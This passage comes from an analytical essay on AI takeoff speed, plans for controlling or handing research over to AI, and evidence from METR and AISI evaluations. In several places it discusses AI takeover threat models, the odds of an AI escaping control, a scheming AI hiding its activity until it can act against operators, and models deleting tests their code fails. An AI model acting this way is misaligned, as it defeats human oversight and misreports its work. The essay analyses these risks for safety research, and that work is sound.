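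Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He suggests automating a huge amount of the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues would also consider training AI on easier tasks in the hope that its good judgement carries over to harder ones, or using scalable oversight to check the harder tasks. But they point out that debate, a form of scalable oversight, usually breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument, which doesn't help much with weighing many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. They don't estimate how likely this kind of failure is, but their argument shows that ruling out scheming wouldn't be enough to make automated research safe to rely on.

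The window could also shorten because alignment research is harder to check than other AI research. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is especially good at AI research and development, because companies put a lot of effort into training it for that work and can verify much of the output. If AI speeds up AI development more than it speeds up alignment, the next and more dangerous system will arrive before the safety research is ready.

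Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) sets out the handover Greenblatt had proposed. After the handover, AI would do nearly all the work of building and aligning its successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with threats such as other companies' AI. He would hand over to AI that is roughly at the level of top human experts and only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable AI is more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. This AI would only need to be good enough to make each new generation better aligned and wiser than the last. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it is to reach the starting point. He thinks that from a good start, and with a lead of about a month over competitors, the AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks.

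This is a more modest goal than having people align superintelligence themselves, but a good start requires an AI that does honest, competent work on messy conceptual problems where people can't check the answers. Handing over at human level makes checking easier, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the AI on the kind of work that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

### How much developers are willing to do

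Precautions, computing power for safety research and a pause before the handover all require sacrifices from a developer. In October 2025 Greenblatt published a set of plans, labelled A to D, for different levels of willingness to make them. He and others have since described roughly what these levels involve.

Plan A needs the most cooperation. In the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a series of alarming advances leads an American president to propose that the US and China regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, assumed that America would be wise but tried to make China's response believable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. It would replace the race with about a decade of slower and more transparent development, much longer than the window in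 Redwood Research's example.

Plan C relies on a single company. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a version by Greenblatt and a colleague, in which a responsible company is 1–12 months ahead of its competitors and willing to slow down for several months. It keeps improving its AI until the AI is capable enough for a handover, then pauses and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. If it expects to lose control of the AI before then, it may have to pause earlier. Greenblatt and the colleague say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to behave less reasonably than the plan assumes. More help from governments, as in Plan B, would allow other options, including sabotaging rival projects.

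In Plan D, the leading company may keep training more capable AI whatever its safety team wants. Shlegeris had described a similar situation in *Ten people on the inside* in January 2025: a careless company in a great hurry, where only ten employees take misalignment seriously. Those ten have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and their colleagues will drop any precaution that gets in the way of their work. By contrast, a cautious developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get round the precautions.

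Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that almost anything useful disrupts someone else's work, and thought 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic. He later conceded that the ten might be able to monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact. Even on Shah's figures, then, some control may be possible at a company that doesn't much care about it, but getting years' worth of safety research out of the AI is far less likely there. If several companies are about equally advanced, Shlegeris thinks the ten should focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave that research to more responsible ones. If the careless company is clearly ahead, he suggests that the others do safety research it can easily adopt.

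## Three public disputes about speed

Every plan for controlling AI, or for handing research over to it, needs enough time to work. Researchers have argued publicly about whether they will have that time. In three of these disputes, someone pointed out an assumption about the future that the other side's argument depended on.

### Smooth progress or a threshold

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy well before anyone built a superintelligence. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI later debated the essay in writing (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), starting from comments Yudkowsky typed as he read it.

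Christiano measured takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world produces. He called takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At a growth rate of $g$ a year, output doubles in

$$t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 3% growth that is about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So Christiano expected several years of growth about six times as fast as normal before anything more extreme. His reason was that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one will already change the world nearly as much. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world that was already strange and probably already alarmed.

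Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he didn't think its effects would be only slightly smaller. The first nuclear reactor, for example, produced almost no power an hour before it started up, though it was already almost critical. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave until it can hide everything and act against them. Earlier AI might also add little to growth, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves hardly any time if approval takes months. And an AI that is good at improving AI might go through the last few stages inside one company before anyone outside noticed.

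They also disagreed about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Yudkowsky estimated that chimps have at least 95% of the machinery of a human brain, yet they have had far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano had already answered in the essay that evolution never selected chimps for being useful, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness at every step, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution is still evidence about which designs are possible. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned a brain for chimp problems into one that could handle nuclear physics as well as flint axes. He argued that AI developers might find a similar change before their less general systems had time to spread through the economy.

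Christiano's point about selection explains why the chimp comparison is weak evidence for a jump, but it doesn't establish that developers will have a smooth path to follow. Yudkowsky was right to call the existence of such a path a substantive assumption about AI rather than a neutral default.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued openly about speed, but they also made less visible assumptions about how AI comes to affect the world. Christiano pictured companies selling whatever works and the economy adopting it, while Yudkowsky pictured regulators and slow institutions holding back every AI until one is capable enough to get around them. Yudkowsky pointed to this difference himself when he complained that the essay was about economic output. For output to double in four years, AI has to get past every barrier to mass adoption, and a much better AI must not arrive in the meantime. A person could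 therefore agree with Christiano that AI improves smoothly and with Yudkowsky that the economy will show little sign of it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky even disagreed about how to describe a "slow takeoff." Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. This is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, say 2045, because a slow takeoff then brings large effects around 2040. But people who expect a fast takeoff often expect superintelligence earlier. If they expect it in 2035, they expect large effects by then, sooner than 2040. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's wording hid this.

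### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction on which they differed. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look ordinary until almost the end, and Christiano expected AI to follow its existing trends for the time being, so an ordinary year was not evidence against either view. They do disagree about the four-year doubling, but if Yudkowsky is right, everyone will be dead before a bet on it could be paid.

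Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, as a test of their disagreement. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

Yudkowsky had called the event at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so its occurrence should at least double the odds that Yudkowsky's model of progress is the better one. A doubling would move someone undecided from 50% to 67%, and someone who gave Yudkowsky's model 30% to about 46%. Christiano had said in advance that losing would be worth one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds, and that it might move him from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff.

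Even this may overstate how much the bet tells us about takeoff. Neither forecaster thought a gold medal was likely. The medal also shows only what an AI can do, while much of the 2021 argument was about how abilities turn into effects on the world. Five independent bets at similar odds, all won by the same side, would shift the odds between the two views by a factor of 32 and be much harder to dismiss. But it was difficult to find even one bet, which suggests that two people can expect nearly the same next few years while disagreeing sharply about what happens in the end.

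### The years missing from *The Problem*

The next dispute began when *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction for newcomers, claimed that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. Greenblatt commented on the forum LessWrong that this seemed false so far for chess, mathematics, essays, programming and even spotting a dog in a picture. He thought it was mostly true for Go only if playing Go "at all" means beating one of the top 1,000 professionals.

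A MIRI author agreed that the passage was exaggerated. Go programs had taken about eight years to get from playing passably to far beyond any human, and chess programs about forty. The author suggested a milder sentence, saying that people usually can no longer compete within a handful of years, and asked whether the main point still held, which was that many people wrongly think skilled humans are close to the limit of what is possible.

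Greenblatt's colleague Shlegeris replied that the milder sentence greatly complicates the case for an AI takeover. If AI systems about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and all other remote work exist for several years before anything far better, he argued, superintelligence will arrive in a very different world. It would be much more obvious that AI was a huge deal, which might serve as an alarm. People could use the human-level AI for alignment research, study it to learn when serious misalignment appears, and try out remedies. They could also use it to protect themselves from superintelligence, or give it the work they wouldn't trust a superintelligence to do. The human-level AI might be misaligned too, but people could probably control it. The outcome would also be harder to predict, because the world would by then be less like today's.

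The control agenda relies on these years. *The Problem* left them out without arguing that they wouldn't happen, so Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought the essay implicitly assumed a fast takeoff.

The MIRI author asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion. One critic answered that it made a takeover about three times less likely. Shlegeris put the chance at about 35%. Another MIRI contributor thought that nobody could predict the shape of the window well enough to rely on it, and that the hopeful stories about it would probably fail together. The contributor also defended the essay as an "opening argument" for newcomers, who mostly have other objections.

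Shlegeris said he objected mainly to how MIRI described its expectations, not to its recommendation. He compared MIRI to someone who warns that America will be invaded on the East Coast without knowing which coast it will be. A larger army may be the right response either way, but listeners can't assess a warning that misdescribes what the speaker expects. Shlegeris has the stronger argument here, because many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI because they expect those years and think they would help. Even a short introduction has room for a paragraph about them.

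### Dragons and practice

Shlegeris had said that some claims depend on fast takeoff, such as the claim that people must solve many problems on the first critical try, with little time to practise on weaker systems. Yudkowsky denied that slow progress would remove the difficulty. He asked readers to imagine a city raising a dragon. Once the dragon is strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city, the inhabitants have to rely on what they learned when it was small. He argued that this is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred with different owners.

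Shlegeris agreed that some risk always remains, but said the analogy doesn't show that the lessons will probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Judging the risk requires saying what changes when AI becomes able to take over, so Shlegeris compared when AI starts wanting to take over with when it becomes able to. If the ability comes much earlier, people will for a while have very capable AI that isn't hostile and can help them. If the desire comes much earlier, people can catch weak AIs plotting and test remedies. People get neither advantage if both arrive together, but Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect that, especially if progress is gradual.

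Another commenter doubted that practice on weak scheming AIs would carry over to strong ones, because an AI can notice whether an opportunity to take over is real. The commenter compared this to a satellite that runs one program in tests and a different one after launch, where the engineers can test only the first.

Yudkowsky then illustrated his view with made-up numbers. In his example, 24 things change between when failures are visible and when they are fatal. People notice early signs of 12 and correctly imagine another 6, but the last 6 take them by surprise. If a third of their solutions fail as a result, everyone dies. A commenter objected that the remaining two thirds could be enough if the solutions back one another up.

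The calculation supports both positions. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent two in three chance of surviving. If all three have to work, the chance of success is (2/3)³, or about 30%. If one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%. The calculation doesn't include the speed of AI progress, although gradual progress should leave fewer surprises to deal with at once. The result depends much more on whether safeguards fail together, and a scheming AI would look for a shared weakness.

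Shlegeris complained that people kept switching between claiming that something was true and claiming that it would be true even if progress were gradual. Yudkowsky had granted gradual progress for the sake of argument, but he soon turned to how people behave. He said that existing models were already deleting tests that their code failed, that nobody had stopped developing new models until they had a remedy, and that our society is nothing like one that patiently looks for every foreseeable problem. Shlegeris agreed that companies would probably be far more reckless than the developers in his argument, but he had been disputing only the claim that practice is impossible.

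By this point they were arguing mostly about whether lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI and whether anyone will make the effort to learn them. Yudkowsky noted that the difference matters for policy. If the technical optimists are right and the only problem is getting society to make that effort, a couple of extra years of testing might be enough and might require less sacrifice than a worldwide shutdown.

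In a longer discussion in the same comments, participants supposed that there would be a window but disagreed by a factor of a hundred about how long it would have to be. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky expected disaster even after a ten-year pause with human-level AI available for research. A commenter sympathetic to MIRI thought Yudkowsky would consider the odds noticeably better, but would still doubt that companies would set the AI to work on the right problems. The same commenter gave a 60% chance that alignment requires many years of difficult philosophical work that AI can do only in part. Others considered even ten years desperately short and would have preferred a thousand.

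The exchange left the MIRI author more convinced that the passage needed a rewrite, and each side learned which step the other rejected. Their estimates of the danger did not converge.

### AI as electricity

Two rival accounts of the future happened to appear within two weeks of each other in April 2025. One was *AI 2027*, a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez summarised it as running from the present to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. The other was *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

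AI can be "normal" in this sense and still be important. The post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives being able to leave most of their big decisions to AI. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their thesis is about the long causal chain between a new capability and its effect on society. Somebody has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI doesn't remove most of these limits. Risks also arise mainly when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to step in. The emphasis on how technology spreads follows a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, as dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*.

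Self-driving cars are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from a loop in which better driving brings better data, but the loop took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Mistakes in medicine can also kill, and one hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor had also surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics.

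The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how much data present AI needs, and future AI may need much less. It adds that hospitals are among the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. It also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two camps disagree about what is already happening in the same profession, but both figures can be right, because having used a chatbot at some point is very different from relying on one for a particular task.

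But adoption by doctors matters little in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the most important users are the AI companies, followed by the government and the military. If a company uses its own AI to build better AI, capabilities can grow enormously before any hospital or regulator adopts anything. The two sides disagree about speed limits because the AI Futures Project places the decisive events inside a company's data centre, while Narayanan and Kapoor place them in the rest of the world. Evidence that hospitals adopt AI slowly therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor only if one already assumes that the important events happen in places like hospitals.

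For the same reason, the two sides named different cruxes. Scott Alexander, who wrote on the AI Futures side, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned AI that improves itself. They replied in AI as Normal Technology that this isn't a crux for them, because an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve such self-improvement, so it looks very much like a crux, at least in one direction. Another critic objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that effects that are gradual at first needn't stay gradual.

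### Whether superintelligence makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that species can't be compared on a single scale of intelligence, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people have gained power mostly through tools, and AI is another tool. The AI Futures Project answered with a joke paper from 2017 that used similar arguments to conclude that no machine could be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

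The joke rebuts the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but not the claim that power has limits. Based on the second claim, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the best possible performance in both fields. Alexander and colleagues saw no reason for the limit to be exactly there, since better methods have raised the standard of forecasting several times since the 1980s. They also argued that evolution never selected people for forecasting.

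Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point, because they count a person's tools as part of that person's abilities, rather than measuring ability by biology, and AI may improve those tools. This could make their prediction impossible to disprove, since AI alone can hardly ever beat a forecasting team that may use any AI it likes. The original wording, which allowed only simple automated tools, is much easier to test.

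Views of superintelligence affect which safety research looks necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't particularly hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, but sees it as an early measure that gives people time to find better ones. It grants that control might work indefinitely in Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario, which it describes as one where AI stays minimally intelligent and doesn't become an agent. Both sides therefore accept control for the AI that Redwood Research has in mind, but disagree about the AI that comes after it.

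### The joint statement

In July 2025, Kapoor (Narayanan's co-author) and Larsen of the AI Futures Project attended a workshop with the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement, which the magazine Asterisk also posted.

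Defining "strong AGI", which had meant different things to different people, helped the group find common ground. They defined it as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They could then agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. Clark (2026) takes a similar view in *Import AI 458*, writing that people cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. Whether strong AGI will arrive within a decade is still an open question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. *AI 2027* gives it a better-than-even chance of arriving within ten years.

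The group also thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the high scores because they doubt that benchmarks measure useful work. The failure to book flights is compatible with the views of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen because they had moved their forecasts later. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. By November the dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

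The two sides agree on policy more than one might expect, and their shared positions don't depend on agreeing about 2035. Both want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to watch for a secret burst of AI improving itself. *AI 2027* expects such a burst to be explosive, while the other side expects outside obstacles to slow it. Both think that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned, and both support research on scalable oversight, interpretability and control.

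One part of the agreement has already weakened. The Asterisk statement describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that can't work on its own for long periods. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote of mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They still expect slow effects on jobs, but they stressed that their argument about misuse is separate, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption therefore offers much less protection against misuse than it does for the labour market, and their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up.

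### Narrowing a dispute and moving it

Disagreement narrowed most clearly in the joint statement, partly because the participants defined their central term, treated the next few years separately from the long run, and wrote together. After the earlier exchange of essays, Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Alexander had talked past them, and they said that moderated conversations worked better. But the participants' agreement about the near future brought back the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Christiano had in 2021. If both sides expect much the same until 2028, events before then will do little to show who is right. The group responded by starting work on measurements that might distinguish the two futures early.

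Choosing what to measure is difficult for the same reason. According to Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team reported that progress had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, but their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was only 17% of the predicted figure. The first number suggests that the scenario is running late, while the second suggests that its central mechanism is much weaker than expected. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view might instead measure how many hours people spend using AI at work.

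In the argument over *The Problem*, making the missing years explicit mostly shifted the disagreement, but this was useful because it led to questions that are easier to check. Nobody can run an experiment on how long takeoff will last, but researchers can test whether a remedy that works on one model still works on the next, larger one, and anyone can watch whether companies wait for remedies before going ahead. Shlegeris said he would start to expect more strange new failures if they kept appearing with each tenfold increase in scale and researchers couldn't have found them in smaller models. Neither side had been as specific about what would change their minds on takeoff itself.

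Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor all think that regulation and slow institutions will hold back AI's effects on the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society will have time to adapt, but Yudkowsky concludes that there will be little economic warning, because a dangerous AI could be nearly finished while growth still looked normal. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence about how long alignment researchers have, unless one also knows whether the danger depends on adoption.

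## Evidence on speed, warning signs and AI-run alignment research

Slow adoption is poor evidence about how much time alignment researchers have, so it makes more sense to look at the models and the companies that build them. The questions that matter most are how fast and how smoothly AI improves, whether it still belongs to the current paradigm, whether developers fix the failures they see, and whether AI can do alignment research. By late 2026 there was evidence on all four, much of it from the companies' self-assessments.

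### Task lengths that grow tenfold a year

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which may be only a few minutes.

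Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that task-length horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the six-month window that Redwood Research feared began now, horizons would roughly triple during it at that rate.

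At this rate, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 22 months. This is a long extrapolation, but it helps show which measurement errors matter. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only slightly more than one doubling and would move the working-year date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

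The same proportional increase in task length can reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that AI has almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of METR's curve than on the recent part.

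Horizons from different sets of tasks are also hard to compare. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original median. The most likely explanation is that the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks of the same nominal length, not that progress nearly stopped over the summer.

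### Benchmarks and real work

The most serious objection to these figures is that benchmark tasks are tidy and have clear answers, while real work is messy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. The horizon in OpenAI's data comes to about 12 minutes.

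A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast at real work as it does on METR's tasks, the gap would delay each milestone by about a year and a half. More importantly, Naam claims that AI is improving more slowly at real work. OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. A slower rate would make the delay longer every year.

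OpenAI's figures for success at a given task length look more like METR's. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents did better on these longer tasks than March's agents had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task agents could manage at a middling success rate more than doubled in seven months.

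Both trends can be real if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. Naam also considers the objection that part of the reliability gap may come from tasks nobody could complete. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap matters for safety plans because a company that can recognise and discard failures gets a great deal from an agent that succeeds half the time, but an agent that works unsupervised needs to be much more reliable.

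### Acceleration inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's research work probably accounted for most of the increase, and it observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Even people who follow the subject closely had expected less, including Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

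Outsiders can check very little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers speed up. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Another interpretation is that progress jumped once. Looking only at Anthropic's public models, one can argue that Claude Mythos was a big step up and that progress was equally fast before and after it. Unreleased models make this argument harder to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump fits well if progress also became about 1.6 times as fast afterwards. A jump alone would tell us little about the next few years. A faster rate is more worrying because better models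 could raise it again.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. That acceleration requires a strong feedback loop, in which better models do more research and the research leads to better models. Models have contributed more labour than Davidson expected, and a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't yet cancelled out their contribution, though it still could later. Some improvements may also appear only when developers train larger models, which requires hardware that AI labour can't replace.

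The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these fields, where a program can check the answers. On another test, WeirdML V2, progress didn't speed up in the same way, though Epoch had too little earlier data to be confident of the difference.

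This evidence favours short timelines, with the decisive speed-up happening inside a few companies. It doesn't yet show whether takeoff would last months or several years. The most useful measurement would be how much each new model speeds up research with the same amount of computation. If the gains shrink over the next few models, lack of hardware is probably holding research back and the window may be longer. If the gains grow, Christiano's several years of visible economic change become much less likely. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish these figures while revealing little about their methods.

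### Smooth progress and a sudden change in hacking

The inputs to AI have grown fairly steadily. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that each year hardware performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10.

General ability has also risen without an enormous leap. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best. Five points is about four months of progress at that rate, so the model beat the trend but was still recognisably a successor to earlier ones.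 Within about a week, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

The ability to break into computer networks changed much more abruptly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. That average gain of six steps was enough to raise the number of complete attacks from zero to three in ten attempts.

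A simple model shows how this can happen. If an attack has $n$ steps and an AI succeeds at each with probability $p$, it completes the whole attack with probability

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

If an attack takes 32 steps, raising the chance of success at each step, $p$, from 0.90 to 0.96 raises the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 27%, and raising $p$ to 0.99 gives 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty and an AI can retry failed steps, so these aren't estimates for any actual model. But almost any task with many necessary steps will go from nearly impossible to routine over a fairly small range of ability.

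AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while both Astra models broke in on every completed run. This contrast is striking, although the test was easier in some ways because it had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

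Progress looks less abrupt on tests with several levels of difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. So part of the abruptness at Zero Energy comes from using a single pass-or-fail task, though an attacker's goal is often a task of that kind.

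A jump in hacking skill is consistent with DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, which allows for jumps in particular skills. It is a bigger problem for AI control, which is vulnerable to an AI that is exceptional only at hacking. Developers also can't easily leave the skill out. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees it emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

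Before each release, developers could publish predictions of how the model will do on dangerous tasks, based on smaller or earlier models. If the predictions were usually right, researchers could get the practice on weaker systems that scalable oversight requires, however fast capabilities rise. Repeated surprises like Zero Energy would support Yudkowsky's view that lessons from weaker systems stop applying when they matter.

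### The recipe of 2025

In 2025 developers built the strongest models by training a large neural network to predict text and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for succeeding at tasks. The best models of late 2026 seem to be built in much the same way, on a larger scale. Anthropic's data for METR covered exactly these stages and the computation spent on each. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, attributes the recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning.

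Genewein and colleagues describe the past decade's progress in algorithms as many small improvements that add up, with few breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They think the form of a future human-level AI is clearer than ever, though not certain. They also think the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. A new paradigm is one of the four routes to superintelligence they list, along with further scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI.

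This favours scalable oversight and interpretability, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because leading companies no longer fully describe their training and could keep an important change secret for months.

In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools. That expectation was wrong if METR is right that the models account for most of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. But this would not undermine his main claim, that someone will discover a far more efficient learning method. Faster AI research could even bring that discovery forward.

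If a system trained by a different method matched the leading models with a small fraction of their computation, that would settle the question in Byrnes's favour. A subtler change would be a leading model that keeps learning while people use it. This would bring the goal drift that DeepMind's plan leaves for later. Developers could check for drift by repeating their alignment tests on copies that have been in use for a long time.

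Developers have clearly changed how they use the models. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and agents can work in teams and build on others' work. A test of one model answering one question therefore covers less of what can go wrong.

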